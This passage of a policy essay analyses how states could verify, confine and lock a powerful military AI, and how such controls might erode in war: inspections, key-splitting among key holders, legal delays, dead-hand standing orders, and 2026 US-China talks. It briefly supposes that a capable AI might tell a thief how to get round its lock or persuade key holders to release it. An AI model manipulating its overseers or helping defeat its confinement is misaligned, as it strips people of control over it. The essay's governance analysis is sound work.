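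Almost none of these measures would catch a release. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of noticing a forbidden project, they would notice about 85% of projects that took 18 months, but they would miss a release that took one day to prepare more than 99% of the time. Fewer people would also know about a release. If each person involved had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 500 staff would almost certainly have at least one informer, while a release arranged by 12 people would stay secret almost nine times out of ten. Secrecy would be even more likely in a war, because telling the enemy is treason.

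Model weights are also much easier to hide than nuclear material. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare the enriched uranium it had left with the records of the plant that made it. Inspectors can't do this for software. An AI with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, fits on a portable drive, so if a treaty required a state to delete its AI, the state couldn't prove that it had kept no copy. Rivals could still look for the chips that a hidden copy would need, but if 100 chips were enough to run it, it would use only 140 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets.

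Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore fairly strongly supports a ban on building such an AI, agreed between states in peacetime, but gives little support to a promise not to release one that already exists.

### Showing enough without giving away secrets

A state with nothing to hide about its AI may still refuse inspectors. Katzke and Futerman cite Vaynman and Andrew Coe, who think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it how to attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train advanced AI separate from those that run military systems. They also think states would accept some exposure because avoiding a race is worth so much to them. This argument is weaker for a state that expects an attack soon.

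Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent years at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they checked what came out but had no right to tour the factory. Inspectors could monitor a confined AI in much the same way, without seeing its weights or reading its advice. They would confirm that no cable or antenna connected the building to anything else, and search for drives that staff might carry out. They couldn't tell whether officers had stopped reviewing the AI's advice, or whether a copy had left before the inspections began.

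In a war, the inspectors would also know where the AI was held, and the enemy could use that information to bomb the building. A neutral country could supply the inspectors and keep the address secret, although the enemy would certainly try to get it. Wartime inspections have some precedent. During the Second World War, Red Cross delegates visited British and American prisoners in Germany. Each side held prisoners from the other, so both had a reason to allow the visits. Germany and the Soviet Union had no working arrangement of this kind, and millions of prisoners taken on that front died. Two states that each had a confined AI might keep inspections going, but probably only until one of them was about to lose.

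Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. They quote Allan Krass's point about nuclear inspections, that verification can only help states that already recognise "the futility and danger of the arms race". They also expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because the prospect of war would discourage cheating. That is plausible for states at peace, but not for the leaders in the opening case, who are already at war.

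### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but about measures far more limited than a treaty. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the same two decisions in *Urgent* (2026) but kept the word "AI". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

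Trade negotiators have run the US-China dialogue on AI so far. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both governments want those talks to continue, which may protect the dialogue. But Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the session, don't command the forces that would use a military AI.

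The next exchange was due in November, on the 27th according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on 24 November, proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before they launch a system.

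The White House gave no starting date for the US-China incident channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other and find technical staff to run the channel. He thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if the governments found a way to protect sensitive information.

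Such a channel might prevent a release that begins with a mistake, though it can't stop leaders who have already decided on one. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power station during a badly designed test. China's leaders might conclude that the United States had released it against them and release their own AI in response. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't under deliberate attack. A phone line wouldn't solve this by itself, since a government that had released its AI on purpose would also call it an accident.

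The two presidents' reported agreement in November to keep humans involved in major military actions is even vaguer. It does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, the losing state in the opening case could approve "the defence of the capital" one evening and let the AI do the rest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

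Reuters reported that the United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the meeting. The restrictions could reduce the number of groups able to run a powerful AI, but they also give China's leaders more reason to fear losing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

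### How states lock up nuclear weapons

Governments have much more experience stopping their own people from using a weapon without permission. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. In the bunkers that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Normally, officers in a second bunker must do the same before a missile will launch.

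Around 1960, American officials found that some nuclear bombs in Europe sat on allied aircraft with little more than a single American guard. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons there. A bomb with such a lock will not arm without the right code, and later versions disable themselves after several wrong attempts.

These measures restrain thieves and disobedient officers, but not the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The officers who receive the order check only that it is valid. A similar system for an AI would stop a desperate colonel from releasing it, but in the opening case the order would come from the head of government.

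A rule that requires several people of similar rank to agree would go further. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. By some accounts, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. These accounts are recollections from decades later and disagree about how close the captain came. Still, they suggest that one more person with the right to object can prevent a drastic act, even when everyone is frightened.

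### Several key holders for an AI

An owner could encrypt the AI's weights and divide the key among several people, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If the owner uses a parabola instead, three people have to cooperate.

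This would stop one person from starting the AI at a new site. But staff have to unlock the weights to ask the AI for advice, and once it is running, anyone in the building could connect it to a network, so the connection needs its own obstacles. If the nearest network cable is 30 kilometres away, connecting the AI takes days of digging instead of a minute of typing. The comparison with bombs also has limits, because a capable AI might explain to a thief how to get round its lock or persuade the key holders to open it.

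Requiring several people to agree can make a mistaken release much less likely. Suppose each of three key holders has an independent 30% chance of approving a release that would be a mistake. The chance of release is about 66% if any one of them can order it, but less than 3% if all three must agree. In a war, the chance that all three approve would be higher, because they would be reading the same alarming reports and their decisions would not be independent.

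A leader could also replace the key holders who refused. If each person had a 30% chance of agreeing, he would need to ask ten people on average to find three who agreed, which might take only a day. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon needed only one person to agree to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office that evening, and the next official in line carried out the order. Key holders therefore need legal protection from dismissal, and at least one should be someone the leader can't easily pressure, such as a judge or an opposition politician. People who would be safe after a defeat would also be a good choice because they have less reason to gamble on releasing the AI.

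### Separating safety judgements from command

The owner could also let people who aren't fighting the war decide whether the AI is safe. A similar arrangement for American nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent, because it began to weaken in the first war that tested it. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs, and the armed forces could get them only on the president's order. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman transferred nine bomb cores to the Air Force. By the end of the decade, the armed forces held most of the stockpile, largely because commanders feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to collect the weapons.

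AI companies have promised a milder form of separation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to supervise all this.

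The accord is one page long. It has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The accord's wording suits escapes better than deliberate releases. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but an owner who releases an AI intends it to have that access. The accord also covers only companies, not armed forces. Its signatories add that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law would help more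 if it let the auditors block a release as well as report on the controls.

### Legal limits on emergency orders

A law could also require a parliament or court to confirm a release, and could make the order expire after a fixed time. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 works roughly like this. A president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and, without its approval, generally withdraw them after 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration kept taking part in the bombing of Libya past that limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". A government that wanted to avoid a law on releasing an AI could similarly argue that it had only adjusted the AI's permissions.

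A 60-day limit would in any case be too late for an AI that could be beyond recall within hours. A required wait before the release would be better, for example 72 hours between the order and the connection. The state in the opening case expects to lose its capital within weeks, so it could wait three days. In that time, testers could examine the AI again, and any officials who had agreed in a panic could change their minds.

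### The dead hand

Every lock or delay can also stop an order that the leaders have good reason to give. Suppose each of three key holders has a 10% chance of being dead or out of reach when the order comes. A system that needs all three will fail 27% of the time. One that needs any two will fail less than 3% of the time, but it is easier to misuse.

Soviet leaders faced an extreme version of this problem in the early 1980s. They feared that new American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in under ten minutes and kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. In response, they built Perimeter, a system better known as the dead hand, which entered service around 1985.

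According to former Soviet officers, the leaders would have switched Perimeter on during a crisis. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the high command, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the crew could launch rockets. These would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the leadership rejected it.

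Perimeter moved a decision about nuclear war from the head of state to a few duty officers. It may also have made a launch on a false alarm less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait instead of firing immediately.

The owner of a confined AI might want something similar. Leaders who expected the enemy to bomb their bunker could order the engineers to release the AI if they lost contact with the government. A damaged telephone cable might then cause a release without any key holder being involved. The leaders might also announce the arrangement, hoping to deter an attack on the capital. An assessor should look for such standing orders, because they may allow a release when nobody in the government is choosing one.

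The owner could also do the reverse and have the AI's permissions expire each day unless the key holders renewed them. This would be safer if the government stopped responding, as long as the AI couldn't keep the permissions from expiring. But the enemy could then disable the AI by killing the key holders, so generals would probably oppose the idea.

Most nuclear powers with large arsenals have said they will not leave a launch to a machine. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and involved in the steps that inform those decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Inspectors don't check any of these promises, and a system like Perimeter, which leaves the launch to a crew in a bunker,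 might well satisfy them.

The promises also don't restrict other uses of AI. A state could give an AI command of all its conventional forces and keep only the nuclear decision for its president. So even if everyone kept them in a war, the promises would make a release less dangerous but not much less likely.

### Which measures would last into a war

The release inequality helps to compare these measures, because each one changes a different part of the decision.

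| Measure | What it changes | What would probably happen to it in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Verified ban on building | The number of holders and the fear that a rival will win | Inspectors leave, but a state without an AI can't build one overnight |
| Inspected confinement | The fear that a rival will release first | It lasts only if neutral inspectors can stay and both sides still gain from it |
| Incident channel | The fear that false alarms cause | The line may stay open, but each side believes less of what it hears |
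| Guaranteed terms for the loser | The cost of defeat | The sides can still negotiate them, if the loser trusts the promise |
| Several protected key holders | The ease of ordering a release | They last if the leader can't replace or bypass them |
| Physical distance from networks | The ease of ordering a release | It lasts until engineers lay a cable |
| Legal limits on emergency orders | The ease of ordering a release | A government can suspend or reinterpret them |
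| Company promises such as the White House accord | The ease of ordering a release, slightly | They have little effect once the army controls the AI |

The leaders in the opening case would accept up to a 44% risk of losing control. If the enemy credibly guaranteed their country's borders, and this raised the value of life after defeat from 0.5 to 0.8, they would accept up to about 22%. If an official who would accept only 15% had a veto, the limit would be 15%. Outside help that cut the chance of defeat from 80% to 60% would lower the leaders' original 44% limit only to 33%.

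The leaders mainly fear the enemy's army, so proof that the enemy's AI was confined would not restrain them and might even encourage them. Verification is therefore most useful before a war, when fear of the other side's AI is the main reason to race.

None of the measures that the United States and China announced in 2026 would make defeat less harmful to the loser or limit who in either government may order a release. A government can set its own limits without waiting for its rival, but it would have to do so early enough that the key holders are in office and legally protected before its forces start losing ground.
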